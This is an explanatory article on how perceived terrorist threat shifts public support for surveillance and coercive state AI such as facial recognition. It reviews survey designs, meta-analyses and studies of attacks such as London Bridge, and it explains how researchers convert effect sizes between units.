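# How perceived threat changes public support for AI surveillance and state coercion

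## What do researchers measure when they say that threat raises support for surveillance?

Governments often respond to an attack, a war or an epidemic with intrusive measures, which are policies that limit privacy, movement, speech or due process in the name of safety. Political scientists and psychologists study whether people accept such measures more readily when they feel in danger. The attacks of 11 September 2001 spurred much of this research. Police forces and armies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify, track and sometimes target people. Whether the older findings apply to these systems depends partly on what the researchers measured.

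On 23 August 2024, an alleged follower of the Islamic State group stabbed three people to death at a city festival in Solingen, Germany, according to DW's *Solingen knife attack prompts tough security measures* (2024). Six days later, the interior and justice ministers presented new powers, which the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Security package following terrorist attack in Solingen* (2024) describes as a response to the attack. The powers included a legal basis for investigators to match suspects' photographs and voices against publicly available data from the internet, according to the German Federal Government's *Greater security for Germany*.

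A month before the attack, *Security under observation* (2024), from the German research foundation Stiftung für Zukunftsfragen, found that 62% of German adults rated their safety above their privacy, up from 46% in 2013. Suppose a pollster had repeated the question in September and got 70%. A newspaper would probably have reported that the attack raised support for surveillance by eight points, and it might have been right. But the increase could also have come from the ministers' speeches or from a different mix of people answering. The foundation's statement also mentions video cameras and email monitoring, which are quite different from a face search across the internet, so the result doesn't show whether Germans would agree to one.

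### Threat, anxiety and coercive AI

Perceived threat is a person's judgement that harm is likely, either to themselves (personal threat) or to their country or community (collective threat). The Deutschlandtrend, a monthly poll covered in DW's *Germany* (2025), measured personal threat through whether people feel safe in public places. Researchers at Universität Hamburg measure something closer to collective threat by asking how worried people are that Germany could end up in a military conflict.

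Perceived threat can differ greatly from actual danger. An American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack is about 1 in 3.5 million, yet over 40% of Americans consistently believe that they or their relatives are likely to be victims, according to a study abstract reprinted in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025).

Anxiety is feeling afraid or on edge. Someone can think another attack on the country is almost certain and stay calm, while someone else knows an attack is unlikely and is still afraid to take the train. Expecting an attack and feeling anxious can have different effects on political attitudes, so careful researchers measure them with separate questions. Many surveys don't separate them. For example, a high answer to the Hamburg question about "worry" could mean that the respondent thinks the threat is likely or that they feel anxious.

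People can also feel threatened by the state. Trüdinger (2019), in *Perceptions of Threat and Policy Attitudes*, separates security threat, such as terrorism and crime, from liberty threat, the sense that intrusive government measures are a danger. She argues that earlier research had paid hardly any attention to liberty threat. If a new surveillance law raises both perceptions, they may have opposite effects on support. A researcher who asked only about terrorism would then see a small effect and miss the reason for it.

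Coercive AI means AI that a state uses to identify, track, compel, detain or use force against people. Live facial recognition is the most familiar kind. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, software compares each face with a watchlist, and officers stop the people it flags. In a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In licence plate networks, roadside cameras log each plate with a time and place, and police can later search the record for a vehicle's movements. Predictive policing software uses past crime data to forecast where offences will happen or who will commit them. Militaries use automated target selection, in which software proposes people or buildings to strike.

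Surveillance law commonly distinguishes targeted surveillance, which collects data on particular suspects, from dragnet surveillance, which collects it on everyone. Facial recognition combines the two. The watchlist is targeted, but the cameras have to scan the whole crowd to find anyone on it, as Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* shows in its account of Croydon. The German proposal likewise involved scanning the public internet to find named suspects. Survey respondents may be thinking of either the search for suspects or the scanning of everyone else.

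### Four research designs

The cheapest design is a one-off correlational survey, in which researchers ask a sample about threat and about policies, then check whether people who feel more threatened also support more of the policies. Trüdinger used this design in a 2016 telephone survey of a random sample of German adults, which covered a broad list of anti-terrorism policies. A good random sample resembles the country's population, unlike most laboratory samples. But a correlation doesn't show that threat causes support. Worried people may have favoured strict policing all along. An authoritarian predisposition (a lasting preference for order, obedience and conformity over individual freedom) could make a person both see more danger and like tougher laws. Support may also affect how people describe the threat, since anyone who backs a harsh law has a reason to describe the danger as large.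 Statistical controls help only with what the researchers asked about.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments.

Survey experiments on this topic usually use vignettes. Randomly chosen groups read different versions of a short text, such as a report about a foiled bomb plot or one about gardening, and then answer the same policy questions. Because the groups are random, a difference between their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the text. Researchers at Universität Hamburg have built such experiments into a repeated survey, varying the framing of a threat from Russia in one wave and of news coverage of the Magdeburg attack in another. Researchers can also use this design to test whether accurate information reduces inflated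 fears. In the American study with the 1-in-3.5-million figure, they gave people the true odds, in some versions with an endorsement from a politician or a senior officer.

A vignette may understate the effect of a crisis, because a paragraph on a screen is much weaker than a real attack and the comparison group has usually heard about terrorism too. It can also overstate how long the effect lasts, because people answer minutes after reading. A text rarely changes only one thing, so if the bomb plot in the story has a foreign perpetrator, hostility to foreigners could change people's answers without anybody feeling less safe. Researchers can ask readers how threatened they feel to check that the text changed this, but that does not prove that feeling threatened changed their support for surveillance.

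To study the effects of real events, researchers use the unexpected-event design. When an event happens to fall during a survey, they compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. One such comparison used interviews from before and after the London Bridge attack. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández describe the design's two assumptions in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*. Excludability means that the timing of the interview affects answers only through the event, and ignorability means that whether someone was interviewed before or after the event is as good as random.

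Both assumptions fail fairly easily. After an attack, the government makes statements and adopts policies, the opposition decides whether to back it, and the media influence how people see the event, so the measured effect combines the attack with all these responses. In the Solingen case, a researcher would have had at most five full days of interviews between the stabbing and the ministers' announcement. Unrelated events can also affect the result. The 2016 attack in Nice fell on Bastille Day, and Muñoz and colleagues point out that a change in political attitudes afterwards might be partly due to the national holiday. Opinion may also have been changing before the attack.

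The people interviewed before an attack may also differ from those interviewed after it, a more technical problem that can bias the estimate just as much. In the 2014 round of the European Social Survey, Muñoz and colleagues found that older people, the less educated and those outside the labour market tended to be interviewed early in the fieldwork. People who needed more contact attempts were interviewed later in 18 of 21 countries. An attack in the middle of fieldwork therefore separates somewhat different populations, and if older people support surveillance more, the estimated effect of the attack will be too low. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference*, a UCLA thesis, argues that interviewers who move from region to region create a similar problem, because the two groups can then differ by place even if the event is a complete surprise. Adjusting for age, education and region helps. Narrowing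 the window around the event also helps, but it leaves fewer interviews and a noisier estimate.

Attacks are also frequent enough that researchers can choose which one to study, and an attack that changed nobody's opinion makes a less attractive paper. In *Fitting z-curves to estimate the size of the UESD file drawer*, Frese (2024) tries to estimate how many such results have stayed unpublished.

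Finally, in a panel, researchers interview the same people more than once. This avoids comparing different populations, and it is the only one of these designs that shows which individuals changed. During the German rise from 46% to 62%, many people could have changed their views in each direction, but two surveys of different people cannot show this. A panel with several waves also shows how long a change lasts. But people drop out, perhaps the most distrustful first, and those who stay may answer differently because they have answered the questions before. Waves are often months apart, so many things besides the threat being studied could cause a change. Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, explores combining a panel with an unexpected event, which should avoid some of these problems where the data exist.

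A result is more credible when it appears both in vignette experiments and in studies of real attacks, because the two designs are prone to different errors.

### From Cohen's d to percentage points

Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers often convert results to a common unit such as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary around the average. If readers of a threatening text average 3.4 on a five-point scale of support, other readers average 3.2, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

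Legislators think in percentages, and getting there takes an assumption. Suppose attitudes to a measure follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and each person says yes if their attitude lies above a fixed cutoff. Threat then shifts the whole curve upwards by d standard deviations. If support starts at 50%, the cutoff lies exactly at the average. After a shift of 0.2 it lies 0.2 standard deviations below the new average, and about 58% of people are above it. If support starts at 20%, the cutoff lies 0.84 standard deviations above the average. The same shift brings that down to 0.64, and support rises only to about 26%. In symbols:

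new support = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old support) + d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ undoes that calculation.

| Support before | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 37% |
| 50% | 54% | 58% | 69% |
| 80% | 83% | 85% | 91% |

A "small" effect can turn an even split into a clear majority but barely change support for a policy that almost everyone rejects. Converting d into percentages is only approximate, because the same average shift could come from a large change in a tenth of the public or a small change in everyone, and the resulting percentages could be quite different. The same raw change also gives a larger d in a sample where people mostly agree with each other, because the standard deviation is smaller.

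### Wording and behaviour

The starting level of support depends heavily on the question. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a UK Home Office survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, carried out in January 2025. When asked whether they supported or opposed the technology in policing, 64% were in favour. When asked about an officer checking a crime-scene picture against a police database, 97% called this at least sometimes acceptable, and 88% said the same of live cameras looking for suspects. People with serious doubts about a use can still call it "at least sometimes acceptable". Under the bell-curve assumption, a threat effect of d = 0.2 would raise the 64% to about 71% but the 97% only to 98%, so two research teams could find the same underlying shift and report very different changes.

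The wording of a poll can also emphasize one side of the issue. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* describes vans that scan faces "to identify wanted criminals", and 64% supported them. The *Biometrics omnibus summary of findings* from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, instead stressed that the technology checks everyone against a watchlist, "not just the people of interest". Between 41% and 51% were comfortable with that, depending on the place. These are separate surveys, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But answers also varied with the question in a single survey by University of Reading researchers, where almost 80% were comfortable with police using facial recognition to search for people on watchlists, and only around 55% trusted the police to use it responsibly.

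Ministers read these totals. A minister called the Home Office's survey findings encouraging in the foreword to *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, the department's consultation on new rules. The paper came out in December 2025, a month after a mass stabbing on a train in Cambridgeshire, but the interviews took place in January 2025, so the survey cannot show how people reacted to the attack.

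People's survey answers may also differ from what they do. Biały and colleagues distinguish an attitude towards AI, which is an evaluation, from acceptance, which they define as willingness to use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people who endorsed contact-tracing apps in surveys never installed one. Some studies look at behaviour directly. *Terrorist attacks sharpen the binary perception of "Us" vs. "Them"* (2022), for example, uses Wikipedia page views to track where attention goes after an attack. Surveillance is harder to study this way because people don't have to sign up to be filmed by a street camera. Researchers could instead look at whether people vote against surveillance, complain, protest or change their route to avoid it. The ICO asked people whether they would avoid an event that used facial recognition, and 31% agreed that they would while 39% disagreed. These answers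 are still only predictions, and it is easy to say you would avoid an event when you have no ticket to give up.

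## How far do terrorist attacks move public opinion?

Any single attack may be unusual, so it is a poor guide to the general effect. In a meta-analysis, researchers collect every study they can find, convert the results to a common unit and average them. Godefroidt's meta-analysis, *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes*, combines 1,733 estimates from 326 studies. The studies cover 1985 to 2020 and more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries.

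She sorted the outcomes into three groups. Outgroup hostility means negative attitudes towards people such as Muslims, immigrants or refugees. Conservative shifts include support for stricter security policies, authoritarian attitudes and sympathy for right-wing parties. Rally effects are rises in support for leaders or in national identification after an attack. All three increased with terrorism, but only slightly, with average correlations of 0.126 for outgroup hostility, 0.131 for conservative shifts and 0.090 for rally effects.

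A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1 and isn't the same as Cohen's d. But when a study compares two groups of equal size, a small r is about half the corresponding d, so these averages amount to d values of roughly 0.25, 0.26 and 0.18. In Godefroidt's example, someone who felt neutral about illegal immigrants would move from 50 to about 43 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Godefroidt gives a separate average for support for stricter security policies at the expense of civil liberties, the outcome closest to surveillance. The average r is 0.164 (a d of about 0.33), which would raise support from 50% to 63% under the bell-curve assumption. An actual attack probably has a much smaller effect, because many of the studies behind this average didn't measure the effect of an attack.

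### Why some studies find larger effects

Some researchers interviewed people before and after a bombing, and others showed people a news clip about one. Many asked people how worried or angry they were about terrorism and correlated the answers with their politics. The average correlation with conservative shifts was 0.158 for perceived threat, 0.178 for emotions such as fear and anger, and only 0.072 (a d of about 0.14) for exposure to a particular act of violence.

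Part of this gap is probably due to bias, since authoritarian predispositions can inflate the correlation in a one-off survey. But the gap would exist even if fear did change minds. Many people who hear about an attack aren't frightened by it, so the average change in opinion across a country will be smaller than the difference between frightened and calm citizens. The average change is the relevant figure for predicting polls after an attack.

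The results for outgroup hostility follow the same pattern. Correlational studies averaged 0.167, while experiments and studies that followed opinion over time each averaged about 0.09. Almost half of all the studies were one-off surveys, which raises the overall figures considerably.

The correlations also varied by country for some outcomes. For outgroup hostility, the average correlation was 0.164 in American studies, 0.160 in Israeli ones and 0.084 elsewhere. For rally effects, it was 0.155 in the United States, practically zero in Israel and 0.053 elsewhere. For conservative shifts, the country made no significant difference.

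Godefroidt's data can't establish why American and Israeli studies stand out, but two patterns may help explain it. Hostility increased most towards groups that people associate with the attackers, and researchers in Israel often ask about such groups. Much of the American research concerns the attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11), which killed far more people than any other attack in these studies. Rally studies that referred explicitly to 9/11 had an average correlation of 0.224, compared with 0.061 for the rest. Whether a manuscript dealt with 9/11 accounted for 32% of the variation in rally effects between manuscripts, and the effects were especially large for support for President George W. Bush.

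The literature also covers a narrow range of attacks and countries. About 61% of the estimates concern Islamist terrorism and only 2% concern the extreme right. Only seven of the 326 studies took place outside Western countries and Israel. The average conservative shift was 0.130 for Islamist terrorism and 0.076 for non-Islamist terrorism. Godefroidt suggests that people may be reacting to who commits the violence rather than to the violence itself, but she had too few studies to test this properly.

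### The average study and the average attack

*Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?* (Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, 2026) added newer studies to this dataset and narrowed it to Islamist terrorism in Western democracies, which excludes Israel. The resulting dataset has 837 estimates from 170 studies conducted between 2001 and 2019. About 42% of the estimates came from natural experiments, such as comparisons of surveys before and after an attack, 38% from correlational designs and 20% from randomised experiments.

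The average effect across these studies was d = 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.27), but Germann and colleagues estimated the effect of an average attack at 0.16 (0.09 to 0.23).

The two numbers differ mainly because researchers more often study the attacks that had large effects. Suppose ten studies cover five attacks. Six examine the same major attack and find an effect of 0.30, while the other four each examine a different minor attack and find 0.05. The average across studies is 0.20, but the average across attacks is only 0.10, because the major attack counts once instead of six times. The second calculation by Germann and colleagues groups estimates by attack in a similar way. It also leaves out studies of terrorism in general, so the two averages rest on slightly different evidence.

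The average effect of 0.16 is a better starting point than 0.22 for predicting the effect of the next attack. An effect of 0.16 would raise support for a policy from 50% to about 56%, and an effect of 0.22 would raise it to about 59%. Both averages mix attitudes toward security policy with outgroup hostility and rally effects, so neither is an estimate for surveillance alone.

The effects also varied widely across the 15 attacks in this part of the analysis. The estimates for 9/11, the November 2015 attacks in Paris and the 2007 Fort Dix plot all exceeded 0.20. The murder of the Dutch film-maker Theo van Gogh in 2004, the Copenhagen shootings of 2015 and the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017 had effects of only about 0.05 to 0.10. The Fort Dix plot, against an American army base, was foiled and killed nobody, so the number of deaths alone can't explain the differences.

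For nearly half of the attacks, the confidence interval included zero because the existing studies are too few or too inconsistent. Those attacks may still have had an effect. The 2005 London bombings are in this group even though their estimated effect was 0.13, not far below the average.

The 15 attacks studied are also a small share of the total. By one count, there have been over 200 Islamist attacks in Western democracies, and researchers probably didn't pick their 15 at random. If the attacks they left out were mostly small and soon forgotten, the true average is below 0.16.

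### Unpublished results

If many null results stay unpublished, the average of published effects will be too high. Egger's regression, a common check, tests whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, as they would if small studies were published only when they found large effects. Another check, trim-and-fill, estimates how many results are missing and recalculates the average as if they were included.

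Godefroidt found little sign of publication bias except in the rally studies. Germann and colleagues found some, but concluded that it was unlikely to overturn their main result, that reactions to terrorism had stayed similar over time. That result could be correct even if the published effects were all somewhat too large, so their conclusion is less reassuring about the 0.22 figure.

Small samples may also have inflated the estimated effects. The median study in Godefroidt's collection had an effective sample of 313 people, but she calculates that a new study would need at least 453 to have an 80% chance of detecting the average conservative shift, and 967 for the average rally effect. A study that is too small reaches statistical significance mostly when chance has exaggerated the effect. The best protection is a very large sample from around the time of a real attack, which Germann and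 colleagues obtained for two attacks in London.

### Have people become numb to terrorism?

Researchers used the London data to test the increasingly popular idea that the public has become desensitised to terrorism. Several studies had found little change in opinion after recent attacks, and Nussio (2020), in *Attitudinal and Emotional Consequences of Islamist Terrorism*, argued for desensitisation using evidence from the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market. On this account, each new attack provokes less fear and anger, and people come to see terrorism as part of ordinary life and stop changing their view of the danger. Calmer media coverage may weaken the reaction further.

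The concept comes from research on violent films and video games, and Germann and colleagues doubt that it transfers well. People can play a shooting game every evening, but Islamist attacks remain rare events for most people in the West, and they differ in their methods, places and victims. Repeated attacks could even provoke stronger reactions if people conclude that the state is failing to protect them.

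In the meta-analysis, the decline in reported effects that seems to support Nussio happened largely because a smaller share of the later studies were American. Reported effects fell by about 0.01 a year from 2001 (p = 0.02), which adds up to 0.18 over 18 years, or most of the average effect. American studies reported effects about 0.14 larger than others, and they made up 63% of the studies conducted before 2005 but only 22% of the later ones. When Germann and colleagues controlled for whether the study was American, along with the number of deaths, the study design, the quality of the sample and the type of attitude, the decline shrank to 0.003 a year and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.44).

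Germann and colleagues also counted the Islamist attacks before each study, both in the same country and across the West. Effects were not clearly smaller when there had been more previous attacks, and the results were similar when they used only natural experiments. An earlier version of the work, *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes* (Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, 2022), reported that studies of recent attacks increasingly found no effect, but the share of null results shows no trend in the enlarged dataset.

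This is good evidence against a steep decline, but going by the reported p-value, a gentler decline of about 0.01 a year would still be compatible with the data after the controls. The control for American studies may also remove some of the decline that the test is meant to detect. If people do become numb to attacks, the first major one should have the largest effect, and the first of this period was 9/11, in the United States. This makes it hard to separate an American effect from a first-attack effect statistically.

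### Two attacks at London Bridge

The London comparison avoids some of these problems because both attacks took place in the same area, each during a general election campaign. In June 2017, three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then stabbed people in a nearby market. Eleven people died, including the attackers. In November 2019, one man stabbed several people, and three people died, including him. Britain had suffered four Islamist attacks in the two years before the 2017 attack, including the Manchester bombing less than two weeks earlier. If repeated attacks desensitise the public, people should have reacted weakly in 2017 and even more weakly in 2019.

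During both campaigns, voters used WhoGetsMyVoteUK, a voting advice application. Users of the website state their views on a list of policies and learn which party agrees with them most. About 80,000 people used it in 2017 and 50,000 in 2019. An ordinary survey may interview only a few dozen people a day, so researchers have to compare weeks before an attack with weeks after it. With so many users, Germann and colleagues could compare those from the last one, two or three days before each attack with those from the same number of days after it. They left out the day of the attack and adjusted for age, education, region, past votes and other characteristics.

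The policy statements on security covered issues such as whether the security services should monitor internet use and whether police should have powers to stop and search suspects. The ranges in the table come from the three lengths of comparison.

| Outcome | Effect of 2017 attack (d) | Effect of 2019 attack (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for tough security policies | 0.15–0.20 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Support for restrictive immigration policies | 0.08–0.11 | 0.06–0.07 |
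| Feeling English | 0.07–0.10 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Feeling British | 0.02–0.04 | 0.03–0.07 |

The effect on security policy was the largest in both years. It would raise support for a measure from 50% to 56–58% after the 2017 attack and to about 55% after the 2019 one. Germann and colleagues' 2022 version matched users from before and after the attacks more strictly, and found that support for tough security policies rose by 3.5 to 5.5 points on a 100-point scale in 2017 and by around 3 points in 2019.

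These estimates held up well when checked. Almost all the major newspapers led with the attacks for the next three days, so users must have known about them. If a different kind of voter had started using the website, views on economic redistribution, state intervention in the economy and environmental protection might have changed too, but they didn't. The users were younger and better educated than the electorate, but weighting the sample to match the census made little difference. The effects were still visible on election day, five days after the first attack and about two weeks after the second.

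The excludability assumption is harder to defend, because both attacks set off arguments about security and immigration in the middle of a campaign, and the estimates include the effect of those arguments. This may not matter much for predicting opinion after an attack, since politicians nearly always respond. But a quieter political response might produce a smaller shift.

The effect on security policy was somewhat smaller in 2019 than in 2017, as desensitisation predicts, but the 2019 attack also killed fewer people and the security questions had changed. Most of the differences between the years weren't statistically significant. The two identity questions, whose wording did not change, gave similar results in both years. Both attacks came late in a long series, so this comparison couldn't detect whether the British public had become less sensitive to attacks between 2005 and 2017. The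 evidence is strong that attacks could still move opinion on security as late as 2019, but weaker that they moved it as much as they had in 2001.

Even so, most of the support for surveillance after an attack existed before it. After the 2019 attack, YouGov found that 77% of Britons thought increased surveillance of terrorists would help reduce the risk. If the attack had moved this answer by d = 0.13, the figure would have been about 73% the week before. The question was about targeted surveillance, so the 77% figure doesn't measure how many people would have accepted dragnet measures.

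### Security policy and hostility to outgroups

After the London Bridge attack, attitudes to immigration moved about half as much as attitudes to security. Other evidence suggests that attacks affect views of outgroups less reliably. In Godefroidt's data, exposure to a particular act of violence had an average correlation of 0.072 with conservative shifts but only 0.044 with outgroup hostility, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

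In *Fear Without Prejudice in the Shadow of Jihadist Threat*, Giani studied how jihadist attacks affected security fears and ethnic prejudice in Israel, the Netherlands, Russia, Sweden, France and Germany. The attacks significantly increased fears about security, while ethnic prejudice fell slightly, if it changed at all. The pattern was the same across ethnic groups, attacks and periods.

Yet *Jihadist terrorist attacks and far-right party preferences*, which used the unexpected-event design in four European countries, found that attacks didn't change support for far-right parties. According to LSE's summary of the research, *The non-effect of jihadist terrorist attacks on support for the far right* (2024), attacks made attitudes towards immigrants and refugees more negative, but also increased confidence in parliament and satisfaction with the government. Prejudice may have pushed people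 towards far-right parties while trust pushed them away.

The studies may disagree partly because they asked different questions. Whether to accept more refugees is partly a question about security, at least for someone who has just watched reports of an attack. In the London data, opposition to refugees from war-torn countries rose particularly strongly. General prejudice against an ethnic group may be harder to change in a few days. In any case, a rise in support for surveillance after an attack isn't simply a by-product of hostility to minorities, since Giani found fear rising without it.

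### Do people rally behind their institutions?

The best-known rally effect followed 9/11. President Bush's approval rating rose from 51% on 10 September 2001 to 85% five days later and 90% a week after that, as Nägel, Nivette and Czymara note in *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*. No American president had previously had a higher rating. Researchers who choose cases like this one will find rallies.

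To avoid this, Nägel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, set the rule for choosing attacks before they ran the analysis. They included every jihadist attack that killed at least one civilian in a participating country while European Social Survey interviews were under way there. This gave them eight attacks between 2003 and 2018, in Israel, the Netherlands, Russia, France and Germany. For each attack, they compared trust in the police, the legal system, parliament and politicians before and after, on scales from 0 to 10, and then pooled the results.

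None of the average effects was statistically significant. Trust in parliament came closest, rising 0.14 points (p = 0.099), while the estimates for the police and the legal system were near zero or negative. Most of the variation was between attacks. The *Charlie Hebdo* shootings in Paris in January 2015 increased nearly every form of trust. After the bombing of a Moscow airport in 2011, trust in the police and the legal system fell. The murder of Theo van Gogh raised trust in parliament but in no other institution, so a study of trust in parliament alone would have found a rally effect.

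With only eight attacks and some small samples, a modest rally could easily go undetected. Only 127 people gave interviews after the 2003 bombing in Tel Aviv, and 297 after the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The attacks in Russia may also have pulled down the average, because without them the estimate for trust in parliament rises to 0.36 points (p = 0.069), which is closer to the result LSE reported for western Europe. A small rise in trust in parliament therefore seems more plausible after attacks in western European democracies than a general rally behind the state, which does not seem plausible.

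Public discontent can increase after a terrorist attack. *Public Sentiment in Times of Terror* (Amarasinghe, 2023) measured discontent through events reported in the media in 135 countries, and compared months with successful attacks to months with failed ones. Discontent was about 11% higher over the 11 months after a successful attack. The measure is based on reported events rather than on what most people think, so a vocal minority could account for much of the increase.

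Nägel and colleagues conclude that governments may face a backlash if they push through questionable policies after an attack and expect a rally in public support to protect them. This is possible, but trust in institutions and support for tougher measures are separate attitudes. A person can think the police failed to stop an attack and therefore want them to have more powers. The London voters moved most on security policy, and that shift did not require a general rise in trust.

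## Why does threat have this effect, and on whom?

The shifts in opinion after the London Bridge attacks were averages, so they don't show who changed their mind or why. An attack may change opinion because people think another one is likely, feel afraid, get angry, or hear a politician they trust ask for new powers. These explanations lead to different predictions about who will accept surveillance and when, so researchers can test them against each other.

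### Perceived threat and anxiety

*Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) found that the explanation is more complicated than frightened people giving up freedom to feel safe. The researchers interviewed 1,549 American adults by telephone between October 2001 and March 2002, about 100 a week. They measured perceived threat with three questions: how concerned people were about another attack on the United States, about biological or chemical weapons, and about becoming a victim themselves or losing a friend or relative. To measure anxiety, they asked how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened when thinking about the September 11 attacks and the American response. They also asked how much the attacks had shaken people's sense of safety. About 86% were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, but only 31% had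 felt scared even sometimes.

"Concerned" is close to "worried", so the two sets of questions could have measured the same thing. Huddy and colleagues checked this with a factor analysis, which tests how many underlying reactions are needed to explain the answers. A model with two reactions fitted well, while a model with one fitted badly. The correlation between perceived danger and anxiety was 0.57, so people who saw more danger tended to be more anxious, but many saw great danger and stayed fairly calm.

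The table compares a person near the bottom of each scale (the 5th percentile) with one near the top (the 95th). The estimates, in percentage points, are for a politically moderate white man who is average in other respects. They control for the other reaction, as well as education, party, authoritarianism and other characteristics.

| Policy | Share in favour | Effect of high perceived threat | Effect of high anxiety |
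|---|---|---|---|
| More military action, even with significant US casualties | 72% | +21 | −14 |
| Compulsory national identity card | 56% | +24 | +9 (not significant) |
| Monitoring ordinary Americans' calls and emails | 31% | +16 | +7 (not significant) |
| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab-Americans | 29% | +23 | +1 (not significant) |

Huddy and colleagues think anxiety lowered support for military action abroad because anxious people try to avoid risk, and such action could provoke retaliation at home. Surveillance posed no such danger to most Americans, who expected the government to use it on somebody else. They had therefore predicted that anxiety would raise support for surveillance as a precaution, and were surprised to find no clear effect. Their estimates for identity cards and monitoring are positive but imprecise, so a small effect is possible. Even so, believing that another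 attack was likely mattered more than being anxious.

These are correlations from a single survey. Authoritarian respondents did perceive more threat, but perceived threat was still the strongest predictor of support for monitoring and identity cards after controlling for authoritarianism. The question about anxiety mentioned the American response, so opponents of the war may have reported fear because of the war. Huddy and colleagues interviewed the same people again in October 2002 and asked only about their feelings towards terrorists. Anxious respondents were still more likely to oppose a war, this time in Iraq.

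This analysis leaves out anger, which may matter. Psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argue that fear makes people feel uncertain and not in control, which makes other risks look larger. In a national field experiment on terrorism published in 2003, Lerner and other colleagues found that fear raised Americans' estimates of risk while anger lowered them. People who see a serious danger are often angry about it, so anger could explain some of the apparent effect of perceived threat on support for military action. Godefroidt's meta-analysis reported a single average for fear, anger and similar emotions, so it may combine effects that partly cancel out.

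### Authoritarian predisposition

Researchers usually measure authoritarian predisposition with questions about raising children, such as whether it's more important for a child to be obedient or independent. The questions don't mention politics, so a terrorist attack is unlikely to change the answers much. But researchers disagree about how an attack affects people with high and low scores.

Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner proposed in 1997 that authoritarianism is a desire for social cohesion that stays mostly dormant until a threat activates it. Authoritarian people then become more intolerant, while everyone else stays the same or becomes more liberal, so the public polarises. Hetherington and Suhay (2011), in *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans’ Support for the War on Terror*, found the opposite pattern in two national surveys. Authoritarian Americans tended to be hawkish and less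 supportive of civil liberties whether or not they felt threatened by terrorism. Less authoritarian Americans were more likely to hold these views if they felt threatened. On this account, threat leads the public to converge on tougher policies, as some people who would normally object come to support them.

A British study seems to support Hetherington and Suhay. Norris (2017), in *Authoritarianism and privacy*, compared people who answered the 2005 British Social Attitudes survey before the London bombings of 7 July with those who answered it after. He looked at whether they thought people should be able to keep their private lives from the government, on a scale from 1 to 7. Support for privacy fell from 6.5 to 5.2 among the least authoritarian quarter. Among the most authoritarian quarter it hardly changed, from 5.95 to 5.93.

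This drop of roughly 0.9 standard deviations is hard to believe, since it is several times the shift in security attitudes after either London Bridge attack. Norris used only 227 of the survey's 4,268 respondents, and those interviewed before the bombings were on average seven years older than those interviewed afterwards. The direction may well be right, but chance has probably exaggerated the size.

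Stevens and Banducci (2022), in *What Are You Afraid of?*, suggest that both theories are correct because they concern different threats. A physical threat is a danger of injury or death. A normative threat, the kind Feldman and Stenner meant, is a sense that leaders don't deserve respect or that society no longer agrees on its values. An attack can make people feel either threat or both. After 9/11, Republicans and Democrats sang together on the steps of the Capitol, which would have reassured people who care about unity. After the Manchester bombing of May 2017, the leader of the opposition linked the attacks to British foreign policy and cuts to police budgets, and newspapers condemned him for his past contacts with the Irish Republican Army.

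Stevens and Banducci tested this with the British Election Study, which was surveying about 1,000 people a day when the Manchester bomb went off. The share who named terrorism or a related problem as the country's most important issue rose from 12% to 33%. It rose most among authoritarian people, but in most cases their policy views varied least with this concern. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, support for keeping Britain's nuclear submarines among the least authoritarian people was 0.42 for those with low concern about terrorism and 0.51 for those with high concern. Among the most authoritarian people, it was 0.64 for those with low concern and 0.63 for those with high concern.

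Normative threat had a different pattern. Stevens and Banducci measured it by how far people placed themselves from the two main parties and their leaders on a left-right scale. The most authoritarian people identified more strongly as British rather than European when this distance was large (0.74) than when it was small (0.61). The least authoritarian identified slightly less strongly as British when the distance was large (0.51) than when it was small (0.56).

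Distance from the parties is a strange measure of threat, because a committed socialist would score high on it even in a calm year. Stevens and Banducci got similar results with other measures, including dissatisfaction with British democracy. But only the rise in concern about terrorism was found by comparing people before and after the bombing. The links between each kind of threat and people's policy views are correlations, and none of the seven main outcomes was about surveillance.

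For surveillance, the evidence supports Hetherington and Suhay, at least when the danger is physical and political leaders are united. This may be partly because someone who already strongly supports phone tapping can't move much further up the scale, however threatened they feel.

### Trust in government

A person can expect another attack and still not want the government to read their email. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004), a survey of Americans shortly after 9/11, found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less. But people with little trust in the government were less willing to give up liberties, however threatened they felt. African Americans were much less willing to do so than white or Latino respondents, even after controlling for other factors.

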